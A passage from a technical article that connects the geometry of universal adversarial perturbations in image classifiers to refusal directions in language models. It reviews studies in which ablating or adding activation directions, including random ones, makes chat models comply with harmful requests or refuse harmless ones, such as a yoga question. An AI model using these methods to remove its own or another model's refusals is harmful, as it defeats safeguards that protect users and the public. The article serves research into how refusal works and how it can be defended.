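κρ² grows with the square of the length, whichever way v points. The last term can be negative, but it grows only in proportion to the length, and in a high-dimensional subspace v · r is usually close to zero. So a long enough vector crosses the boundary with high probability. Averaging over images, as in the flat case, then shows that at least one vector works on most of them.

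The number of dimensions therefore has opposite effects in the two theorems. In both, a larger subspace reduces a random vector's component along each normal vector. This makes the problem harder when the boundaries are flat, but easier when they curve around the images, because the component then mostly interferes.

This bound is also tighter than the flat one. If the disc condition holds for every direction in the example, a direct calculation shows that random vectors of length 3.6 succeed on 90 percent of images, compared with the guaranteed length of 5.6.

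The theorem doesn't prove that any real network has such a subspace. If a network's boundaries bent away from its images in every direction, the network would meet none of the theorem's conditions.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the shared curved subspace in LeNet, a small early network, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed how the boundary bends there. They then averaged the results and kept the directions in which the boundary bent most strongly towards the images.

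They then tested 1,000 new validation images. When the subspace was small enough, the boundary near these images also bent towards them, on average over random directions in the subspace. So the 100 training images shared this geometry with the new ones.

The researchers then followed the method from the proof, drawing random vectors from the subspace and scaling them to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools the network on most images. If the √d rule holds for LeNet, the scaled vectors were roughly 11 units long. They fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of unseen images. The 2016 procedure needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a comparable rate.

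Random vectors from a subspace of normal vectors did worse in the same test. This fits the limit of about half for flat boundaries. That limit doesn't apply to a boundary that curves around an image, because vectors of either sign can cross it. The limit is only approximate for a network with ten classes, but 85 percent for random vectors is hard to explain with flat boundaries alone.

The curvature measurement is weaker evidence than the fooling rate because it is an average over directions, taken at the boundary point nearest to each image. The theorem requires the boundary to bend by at least κ along most individual directions, and the disc to contain the image's region as far out as the perturbation reaches. The average can be positive even if the boundary bends the wrong way along a large minority of directions.

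Evidence from larger networks supported this. The 2016 procedure took no account of curvature, but CaffeNet's boundary bent strongly towards the images in slices along the perturbation that the procedure had found. In slices along random directions, the boundary was almost flat. Random vectors from the CIFAR-10 subspace were also nearly perpendicular to each other, like the different perturbations that the 2016 procedure had found for one network.

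### Both signs lead to the same class

Jetley and colleagues tested a more specific prediction of the curved model on several small networks. If the boundary of a class curves around images from other classes, moving an image far enough either way along the curved direction should push it into that class. If the boundary were flat, the class's score would rise one way and fall the other.

Their measurements matched the curved model. For each network, they chose a target class and followed the direction in which its boundary bent most strongly towards other images. Moving either way along it raised the target's score until it exceeded those of the other classes. Moving along directions with strong negative curvature lowered the target's score and pushed images out of the class. Along directions with almost no curvature, the scores barely changed over a wide range.

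At any point, a boundary that bends towards the images on one side bends away from those on the other, so a perturbation that exploits the bend moves images into a class more readily than out of it. This hardly matters in a network with 1,000 classes, because nearly all images start outside the target class. With two classes, the perturbation could leave about half the inputs unaffected, much as a fixed vector does when the boundary is flat.

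Jetley and colleagues also found sensitive directions without using curvature. They used only the shortest perturbations that change the label, which are the normal vectors in the flat theorem, and the resulting directions were similarly important for classification. So the two theorems may describe overlapping sets of directions in real networks, despite their different assumptions.

### Mostly flat, and bent the other way on average

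This seems to conflict with the success of the √d rule for random noise, which Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 only for boundaries with small enough curvature. How can boundaries be flat enough for that rule and still curve around most images?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the boundary's curvature in all directions. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, which describe how much it bends along each of 3,071 perpendicular directions. In LeNet and a second small network, near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the great majority of these curvatures were close to zero, and only a few directions were strongly curved. A random vector has only a small component along each of those few directions, so it meets an almost flat boundary and the √d rule still holds.

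Along the strongly curved directions, the decision boundary bent away from the images more than towards them. The average principal curvature was negative near 97 percent of the images for LeNet and 94 percent for the other network. In the published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) reported the same bias for ImageNet.

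The boundary can bend towards the images within a subspace even when its average curvature is negative. Suppose 50 directions have a curvature of +0.1 and 3,000 have −0.002. The total is 5 − 6 = −1, so the average is negative, but the 50 positive directions could still supply universal perturbations. The curved theorem assumes only that such a subspace exists.

The 2017 measurements also showed that the boundary curves strongly along similar directions near different images. The researchers estimated these directions from 100 images, then found that the boundary near unseen images was several times more curved along the leading ones than along random directions. They measured the amount of bending without its sign, so this result alone can't show that the boundary bends towards the images along the shared directions. The evidence for the sign comes from the separate CIFAR-10 test.

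They also built a subspace from the 200 leading shared directions and calculated how much of various vectors' length lay inside it.

| Vector | LeNet | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest perturbation that changes a label | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random vector | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The shortest perturbations that change the network's label have large components along the shared directions, to which the network is most sensitive. Ordinary photographs differ little from one another along these directions. This helps explain how a network can be accurate on new photographs and still have a universal weakness that testing on more photographs seldom exposes.

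### A new measurement of curvature

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using a different method and newer networks. They argued that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong and derived their own from differential geometry.

Paiton and colleagues made their main measurements on ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Many image classifiers contain functions with sharp corners, so their boundaries are flat pieces joined at angles, and curvature isn't well defined at the joins. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had dealt with this by approximation. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with smooth functions, which had little effect on accuracy.

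For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 perturbations. They measured curvature for 50 images, using the first ten directions for each.

The boundary near every image curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, both over the whole image space and within the subspaces of sensitive directions. Curvature was still linked to vulnerability, since it was more extreme within the sensitive subspaces than within random ones.

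The boundary also stayed close along many perpendicular directions. In the ordinarily trained network, a perturbation of length 0.25 in pixel units cut accuracy from 95 percent to 2 percent along each image's most sensitive direction, and to 10 percent along its tenth most sensitive. This supports the idea that vulnerable directions fill sizeable subspaces.

### Does the remeasurement undermine the shared subspace?

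Fawzi and colleagues had already reported part of this result, a negative average curvature over the whole space, in 2017, in the same month as the theorems. The new result confirms their finding in larger networks with a more carefully derived method. It counts against any general claim that decision boundaries bend towards images, but the theorem for curved boundaries doesn't depend on such a claim.

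The negative average curvature within the sensitive subspaces is harder to reconcile with the idea that positive curvature is usually what makes a direction sensitive. The directions to which a single image is most sensitive often seem to be sensitive simply because the boundary is near.

Those subspaces differ from the ones in the theorem, however. Paiton and colleagues built a new subspace for each image from directions in which that image's boundary was close, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one subspace for all images from directions in which the boundaries bent towards the images on average. A direction can be fairly unimportant for each image separately and still be the best compromise across thousands of images. Paiton and colleagues point out this difference, and they didn't measure a subspace shared between images.

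Paiton and colleagues tested the published curvature formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is known to be 1 divided by the radius, and found large errors. These errors raise the possibility that the older team's formula gave the shared subspace the wrong sign. A formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016 first removes the component along the normal vector, then measures the bending. For a circle of radius 0.1, the correct curvature is 10, and the formula's average error was 5. It would have exactly this error if it returned two values, the correct 10 and a spurious 0 for the normal direction. The other entries for this formula follow the same pattern, so its curvatures along the boundary appear to be right.

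The formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's later thesis did much worse, with errors in the tens of thousands for large spheres. As printed, it omits a step that scales the normal vector to length 1, so it fails to remove the normal direction properly. If the 2017 computation also left out that step, the supposedly curved subspace could have included normal vectors, but if the omission was only in the notation, the signs should be correct. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier values may have been right for the cases their authors studied.

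The 85 percent fooling rate does not depend on the curvature formula, because the researchers measured it by adding vectors to unseen images and counting changed labels. An error in the formula would cast doubt only on the explanation for why the shared subspace works. Jetley and colleagues saw images enter the same class whichever way the images were moved along a direction, which supports the curvature explanation, although they found their directions with a closely related method. Settling the matter would require estimating a shared subspace from one set of images and applying the corrected measurement to it near another set.

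Paiton and colleagues also examined adversarial training, in which developers train a network on perturbed images with the correct labels. This training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. The perturbation of length 0.25 that had cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 2 percent cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 91 to 80 percent.

Flattening the boundary rules out only one of the two theorems' guarantees of a short universal perturbation. As κ approaches zero, the length that the curved theorem guarantees grows without limit. The flat theorem still applies if the normal vectors share a small subspace. Robustness under this theorem improves with distance from the boundary, because the guaranteed length is a multiple of each image's shortest distance to it. Doubling that distance for every image doubles the guaranteed length.

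## Does refusal in language models have that geometry?

According to the theorems, one perturbation might work on most inputs because the shortest routes across the decision boundary share a few dimensions, or because the boundary bends towards most inputs along the same directions. Nobody seems to have measured either property for refusal. Researchers have instead looked for directions in the activations that separate refused requests from answered ones, or that change a model's behaviour when added or removed. Their results fit the first explanation fairly well but barely test the second.

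### The first experiment

Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction, r, for each of 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To get r, they subtracted the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones, at one layer and token position. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of requests have in common, such as being instructions in English, and keeps what differs on average. That can include more than refusal, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary.

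To test whether the direction affects refusal, the researchers removed it and added it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, and removing the direction made refusals much rarer and unsafe answers common. Adding the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests made the models refuse those too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't list them because the information could be dangerous.

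Ablation alone is weak evidence that the direction causes refusal, because ablating it might damage something general that refusal needs. The addition experiment shows that the direction can also produce refusal, since adding it makes a model refuse a question about yoga.

Arditi and colleagues tested an edit equivalent to ablation on another 159 harmful requests in six models, each with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Compliance ranged from 4 percent in the largest Llama 2 model to 84 percent in a Qwen model. The low rates all came from Llama 2 models and depended heavily on the system prompt, so ablating one direction can make a model comply with most harmful requests under one system prompt and with few under another.

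### What a flat boundary would predict

The theorems were about images, but they require only points, distances and a boundary. At any given layer and token, a language model's activations for different prompts are points with distances between them, and a boundary separates the prompts it refuses from those it answers.

| In the theorems | Counterpart for refusal |
|---|---|
| Image x | Activation h for a request that the model refuses |
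| Change of label | Change from refusing to complying |
| Shortest perturbation r(x) | Shortest change to h that ends the refusal |
| Shared subspace S | A few dimensions that contain most of these shortest changes |
| Universal vector v | One vector added to h for every request |

Suppose the refusal boundary is flat, and let n be its unit normal vector pointing towards the complying side. If 90 percent of refused requests lie within 8 units of the boundary, adding the single vector 8n moves that 90 percent across it.

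For images, the flat theorem guarantees only a universal direction, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary need opposite signs. Refusal is close to a two-class decision, and only the requests that the model refuses matter here. These all start on the same side of the boundary, so if the boundary is nearly flat, a single universal vector works for all of them with the same sign. This argument extends the theorem to language models, which the original paper does not do. It also assumes that the model either refuses or complies, which is less true of models trained to give partial, safe answers.

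As with images, a vector at less than a right angle to a request's normal can move that request across the boundary if it is long enough. One vector can therefore work for many requests whose normals differ, as long as it has a reasonably large positive component along most of those normals.

The difference of means, r, may not be that vector. If the activations in each group spread out equally in all directions, the flat boundary that best separates the groups is perpendicular to r. If the spread is unequal, the best boundary tilts. For two bell-shaped groups with the same covariance matrix Σ, the normal to the best boundary points along Σ⁻¹r. With r = (1, 1) and a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the normal points along (0.25, 1), which is 31 degrees away from r. The boundary that best separates two sets of requests may also differ from the one the model uses.

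Directional ablation further complicates the comparison because Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer, while the theorems describe a single move at a single point. Adding a vector at one layer matches the theorems more closely, although researchers usually add it to many tokens at once and the theorems treat each input as one point.

### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not whether other directions would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of averaging activations, they optimised directions so that adding one would make refusal steadily more likely as its strength increased, and ablating it would end refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

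They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N for which every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

has the same effect. Such mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and tested each cone with 256 random mixtures. The weakest mixtures became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. Larger models have longer activation vectors (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against 1,536 in the smallest), which may leave room for more such directions.

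A cone is compatible with the flat model. If five perpendicular unit vectors all make the same angle with n, the single normal of a flat boundary, each has a component of 1/√5, or about 0.45, along n. Adding any one of them therefore crosses the boundary at 2.2 times the shortest distance, and every unit vector in their cone crosses it at that distance or sooner. Addition would reveal a five-dimensional cone even though the boundary has only one normal, so the cone's dimension can't be used as a measure of m, the number of dimensions that the normals fill.

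Ablation is a harder test. If an activation's refusal signal lies along n, ablating one of the five vectors removes only a fifth of it, which should rarely be enough to prevent refusal. The cones still passed. This may be because a small loss in an early layer causes later layers to add less of the refusal signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found a similar effect when they ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions. The other became weaker in later layers, so perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism.

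*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that, in one small model, the direction a classifier used to tell refusals from wrong answers was 81 degrees from the direction of an internal feature that controls refusal. Pushing the activations along either direction smoothly increased that feature's activity.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is the normalised inner product, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors.) The researchers found several such directions in each model, and each weakened refusal more than random directions did. In the small Gemma model they examined most closely, ablating more of these directions together weakened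 refusal further.

This conflicts with the claim that refusal is one-dimensional, since directions that don't affect each other and have a cumulative effect are hard to explain with a single mechanism. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, and each further direction was weaker. They also enforced independence during the search, so the result shows that such directions exist, but not how much the model ordinarily relies on them. Changes to the input text could suppress at least one of the directions, so that one isn't purely a product of editing activations.

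The flat theorem does not require the normals to lie in a single dimension. If they filled five dimensions, it would still guarantee a universal direction that fails on at most 10 percent of inputs, but the guaranteed length would be about 37 times the shortest distance instead of 16.5. Both figures are loose, and a language model might produce nonsense long before a perturbation became that large.

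### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets contained harmful requests, and one contained harmless requests that sound harmful. Others contained requests that were incomplete, asked for things the model can't do, or treated the model as a person. In a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

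Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The researchers tested them on 200 requests, half of which called for refusal. The unmodified model had refused half of each group. With a direction added, the Gemma model refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 percent of those it should answer. The refusals differed only in wording. For instance, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human.

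Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. A flat boundary would produce the same result, because moving far enough along any vector with a positive component along the boundary's normal crosses it. However, the test was not very sensitive, because the model refused almost everything at these strengths, which would hide most differences between directions.

Ablation did distinguish between the directions, and the angles suggest why. Suppose the refusal signal for one kind of request lies along a unit vector b, and someone ablates the direction a for another kind. If their cosine similarity is c, the share of the signal that remains is

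1 − c²

If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating one leaves 75 percent of the other's squared length. The average of 11 directions with pairwise similarities of 0.5 has a similarity of about 0.74 with each of them, so ablating the average leaves 45 percent. Addition doesn't have this limit, because a longer vector can compensate for low similarity.

This rough calculation ignores interactions between layers, but it matches the overall pattern. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets ended 70 to 87 percent of refusals in the three models tested, while ablating most of the single directions ended far fewer. There were exceptions, including a single direction that ended 74 percent of refusals when ablated in a Qwen model.

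Some of the ablation results are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues report that safety refusals collapsed when they ablated the safety direction, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. The refusal rate on incomplete, impossible and similar requests remained roughly 30 to 50 percent. On a pooled set of requests, however, ablating the same direction ended only 2 to 14 percent of refusals of requests labelled harmful. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the experiment is better evidence that the directions differ than of how much any one of them controls refusal.

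Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a small number of recurring features. A few features were active in every kind of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few kinds. The 11 directions may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Kinds of refusal are hard to compare when the requests also differ in subject and style, so Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, the model should refuse one request because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. Each of these two has a near-identical version that the model should answer. For example, a question about finding a phone number might name someone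 who doesn't exist or a real private person.

In three models and retrained versions of them, the researchers computed one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. They found each direction by subtracting the activations for answerable prompts from those for the matching refused prompts. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees.

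Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared with the other and a remainder, and found that the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This sounds like further evidence of a common mechanism, but it follows directly from the similarity c. Their shared direction lies halfway between the two, so the length is always

√((1 + c) / 2)

Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of length 0.71.

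A transfer test was more informative. The researchers trained linear classifiers, or probes, to tell refused requests from their partners using the activations. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50. A flat boundary fitted to one kind of refusal can therefore work well on another even when the reverse isn't true.

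These similarities are higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Son and colleagues matched the subject and wording of their requests and reported results from the best layer. Joad and colleagues compared requests from different datasets, so differences in topic could have made their directions less similar. Both found directions that are related but clearly not identical.

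### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model could refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because something else triggers a refusal. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal, since most harmful requests in the sample are also refused. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful.

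The danger cited in the yoga reply may therefore not be why the model refused. The model may have generated the refusal first and then a reason to fit it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction, computed at the instruction, and the refusal direction, computed later in the sequence, had a cosine similarity of 0.16, which makes them nearly perpendicular.

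Refusal may have different boundaries, with different normals, at different layers and token positions. While the model is processing the request, the smallest activation change that prevents a refusal might be one that makes the request seem less harmful, whereas just before the reply starts, it might be one that suppresses the refusal itself. The boundary could be nearly flat at each of these points and still have a different normal at each, so any measurement has to fix the layer and token in advance.

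### Is there a separate safety subspace?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* appears to contradict all of this. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five open models for directions that affect only safety. They looked first at the weights and found that the directions in which safety training had changed them most also strengthened the effects of other kinds of training, whether the new data taught mathematics or harmful behaviour. Removing those directions from a mixed update made the models less harmful but also less useful.

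Ponkshe and colleagues then compared activations for mathematics problems with activations for two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each of the three sources. For each source, they found the dimensions that account for most of the activations' overall size, and measured how much these dimensions overlapped between sources. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. They concluded that safety isn't linearly separable.

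The activation experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Activations for harmful and harmless requests could share nearly all their main dimensions and still lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. In the same way, two floors of a large building extend in the same horizontal directions, so a measure of overlap between their main dimensions would be close to its maximum, yet height separates them perfectly. Son and colleagues' probes separated unsafe requests from closely matched harmless ones with 82 to 86 percent accuracy, so the two are clearly linearly separable to a large extent.

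The experiments are evidence against a separate part of the model that handles only safety. This matters for defences meant to protect or isolate such a part, but a universal perturbation doesn't require one.

### The same direction in 14 languages

A universal direction should work across inputs, so it helps to test it on inputs very different from those used to compute it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test requests in each. The languages use seven writing systems.

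Ablating a direction computed from English requests greatly weakened refusal in all the languages that the models normally handle safely, and so did ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Under the flat model, even requests that share almost no words would need a perturbation in nearly the same direction, and the parallel directions meet that requirement if they are close to the normals.

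Across languages, the distance to the boundary seems to vary more than the boundary's orientation. Wang and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless activations with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for clearly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In a Llama model, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for four other languages. The gap was smaller in a Gemma model, which scored 0.31 for English and between 0.23 and 0.29 for the others. Harmful requests that the models answered without any intervention lay between the two groups. In the flat model, the other languages share a normal with English but have a smaller d(h), so a shorter vector is enough to cross the boundary.

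*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found less uniformity across 18 languages. The study used probes to identify the dimensions that reveal harmfulness in each language. For the languages with the least training data, these dimensions were nearly perpendicular to the English ones. In languages with somewhat more data, probes could still detect harm reliably, but the activations often didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

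Before computing directions, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that hadn't triggered a refusal signal, and the remaining requests shared a direction. Ifebi and colleagues studied how models represent harm, including in requests that don't cross the refusal boundary. A universal perturbation against refusal concerns only requests that the model would otherwise refuse, so the results of Wang and colleagues are more relevant to it. However, their requests were all translations of the same English set, so they varied much more in language than in content.

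### How many dimensions do the normals fill?

The flat theorem depends on m, the number of dimensions shared by the normals. There seems to be no published estimate of m for refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) comes closest, but it studies only one OLMo 2 model, with a billion parameters.

Labunets took the activation for each harmful request, subtracted the harmless mean, and stacked the results as the rows of a matrix. He then computed the matrix's stable rank from its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … (largest first):

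stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

This number is 1 if all the rows lie on one line, and 10 if they spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions. It was only about 1 to 3 for sets of 60 requests in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

A low stable rank does not by itself show that m is small, because the rows can still vary in many directions. Suppose each row is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 3, and the individual parts scatter over hundreds of dimensions. The stable rank would be about (9 + 9) / 9 = 2, although half of the total squared length is scattered. The rows also describe where the activations are relative to the harmless mean, not the orientation of the nearest boundary.

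Labunets came closer to measuring the normals when he computed gradients, which show how a small change to an activation affects the probability that the reply opens with a given refusal word. A gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which that probability is constant, just as a normal is perpendicular to a boundary. However, he computed the gradients for particular opening words, and at the requests' own activations rather than at points on the boundary between refusing and complying. He also calculated how a small training step based on each gradient would move the activations. These movements again had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, and their main axis had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

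The study also suggests that the concentration comes from repetition in the training data, which often contains many refusals that start the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". Labunets represented the first words of a set of refusals as a matrix and proved that its stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common first word. The stable rank is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 4 if four first words are equally common. When he fine-tuned the model to refuse with up to 16 different openings, the stable rank of the activations rose and ablating a single direction prevented fewer refusals.

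This would make refusal different from image classification, where the shared normals are a by-product of learning to tell many classes apart. Refusal training teaches a model to answer many different requests with a small set of nearly identical outputs, so a shared direction is less surprising. In the OLMo model, no effective refusal direction appeared until after instruction training. But the evidence comes from a single small model, and Labunets tested each direction on the same requests he had used to compute it, so his experiments don't show how well the directions work on new requests.

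### The missing curvature measurement

There is even less evidence on whether the theorem for curved boundaries applies to refusal. No one seems to have published an estimate of the refusal boundary's curvature in activation space. A related paper, *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), extends the formal definition of a decision boundary from classifiers to language models, but it doesn't measure the curvature of the refusal boundary.

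*Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) shows a curved boundary between desirable and undesirable activations in a Qwen model. The boundary comes from a separate model trained to score the activations. The plot also uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts shapes and distances, so a curve in the plot may not correspond to a curve in the original space.

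*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports a different kind of nonlinearity. In a Llama 3 model, activations sit in basins, regions where the model tends to correct small perturbations. Many tokens in the reply to a harmless request had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. If small perturbations fade and larger ones move the activation into another basin, the effect of a perturbation isn't proportional to its size. The boundary between two basins could still be flat or curved.

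A direct measurement could follow the work on images. It needs a score that is zero on the refusal boundary, and Wang and colleagues already use one for another purpose:

f(h) = log P(reply opens with a refusal word) − log P(reply opens with any other word)

For a fixed layer and token, a researcher would find the nearest point with f = 0 for each of many refused requests. The gradient of f there gives the normal. The researcher would then stack the normals in a matrix, whose singular values would show how many dimensions the normals fill. The signs of the normals would show whether one vector could work for most requests.

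The curvature comes from H, the matrix of second derivatives of f. Along a unit vector u that is perpendicular to the normal, it is

κ(u) = −(uᵀ H u) / ‖∇f‖

where ∇f is the gradient. A positive value means that the boundary bends towards the refused request. To test the theorem, the researcher would choose the directions with the highest average curvature on one set of requests and measure them again on another. As with LeNet, an average over directions would not be enough to confirm the theorem's assumption.

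The score depends only on the opening word, so it can misclassify a reply that begins with an apology and then complies, or one that begins helpfully and then declines. The researcher would have to check a sample of boundary points against complete replies.

A simpler test, like the one Jetley and colleagues ran on images, compares the effects of adding and subtracting the same vector, and needs no second derivatives. Near a flat boundary, the two have opposite effects on refusal, while near a curved one both can end it. The existing experiments mostly show opposite effects, which favours the flat model. But Wollschläger and colleagues selected their directions for this behaviour, and Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from a difference between refused and answered requests, so neither team was likely to find a curved direction. Random vectors avoid this bias, and near a flat boundary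 they should have very little effect unless they are extremely long.

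## Why can random or unrelated directions weaken refusal?

Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors make models answer some harmful requests. Such vectors should have little effect near a flat refusal boundary, so this is probably the hardest result to explain with the flat model.

### A thousand random directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions and added them one at a time to the activations of two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while each model responded to 100 harmful requests. Without an added direction, both models refused every request. With one, Llama complied 4.6 percent of the time on average and Qwen 3.8 percent. Llama's rate ranged by subject from 0.1 percent for sexual content to 13 percent for fraud and deception.

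Many of the directions weakened refusal, so a few outliers don't account for these averages. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 directions made the model comply with at least five of the requests, and in Qwen, 313 did.

The researchers also tried 1,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama, which usually correspond to recognisable concepts. These features were about as damaging as random directions, again with an average success rate of 4.6 percent, and the most effective ones represented harmless-looking concepts. The best single feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests. The comparison probably favours the features slightly, because the researchers added them at a later layer than the random vectors. In a separate test on one request, using the same layer and strength, features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues also report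 that a combined vector produced, on average, about four times as much compliance on unseen requests as random vectors did, although it did poorly on one large model.

The baseline of zero comes from a single reply to each request, in which the model always chose the most probable token. It doesn't measure how often ordinary variation, such as rewording the request or sampling another reply, would also have ended a refusal. Some of the 4.6 percent may come from requests that the model was already close to answering.

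### How much of a random push points towards compliance?

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction has an average size of about

√(2 / (πd))

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and the refusal direction averages 0.0125, ignoring sign. Korznikov and colleagues pushed activations by 0.75 times their typical length. Such a push typically moves an activation along the refusal direction by 0.75 × 0.0125, or about 0.9 percent of that length. Half of the random directions move it deeper into refusal.

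The whole push is much larger than the perturbations in the image experiments, which were limited to about 4 percent of a typical image's length. Random noise usually has to reach about 40 percent of an image's length to change its label (a noise length of 20,000 for an image length of 50,000). A random push of 75 percent would therefore change many labels even if every boundary were flat. The success of random vectors does not by itself contradict the flat model, because whether a push succeeds depends on how close the boundary is.

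A flat refusal boundary could produce the observed average if a typical refused request lay about 2 percent of an activation's length away from it. The component of a random push along the boundary's normal vector varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.75/√4,096, or 1.2 percent of the activation's length. It exceeds 2 percent in 4 to 5 percent of draws, which is about how often the Llama model complied. Nobody seems to have measured the actual distance from refused requests to the boundary.

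### Different directions work on different requests

Suppose the refusal boundary is flat, with the same normal vector for every request. Adding the same random vector to every activation then moves them all the same distance towards the boundary, so a direction that ends refusal for one request also ends it for every request closer to the boundary. Success on one request would be strong evidence that the direction works on others.

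Korznikov and colleagues found that a direction that had worked in one category of harm was rarely much more likely than usual to work on a random request from another category. Features that worked on the most resistant categories were more likely to work on the easier ones, as a shared normal would imply, but only slightly. The researchers conclude that testing each feature on a few harmful requests can't reliably screen out the dangerous ones.

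The flat model can survive this if each request's normal is partly its own. Write the normal for request i as

n_i = a s + b u_i, with a² + b² = 1

where the unit vector s is common to all requests, and u_i belongs to request i and is perpendicular to s and to the other requests' u vectors. Under a random push, the movements towards two requests' boundaries then have a correlation of a². With a = 0.5, the correlation is only 0.25, so a random vector's success on one request says little about its chances on another. Yet a vector along s still crosses every boundary, at twice the shortest distance. One strong refusal direction can therefore coexist with a great many weak ones that work on only a few requests each.

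Researchers could test this version of the flat model by measuring how large a change is needed to end a refusal. If the model is right and a is about 0.5, a change tailored to a single request should need to be about 2 percent of the activation's length, and the shared vector about 4 percent. If the changes needed are much larger, a flat boundary can't explain the effect of the random vectors.

### What else could such a large push do?

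A large push could weaken refusal without moving the activation towards compliance at all. One way is through normalisation. Language models of this kind rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. A random push is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so by Pythagoras it changes the activation's length from 1 to

√(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25

The rescaling then shrinks everything already in the activation to 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of its usual size. This includes the refusal signal, whichever way the random vector points.

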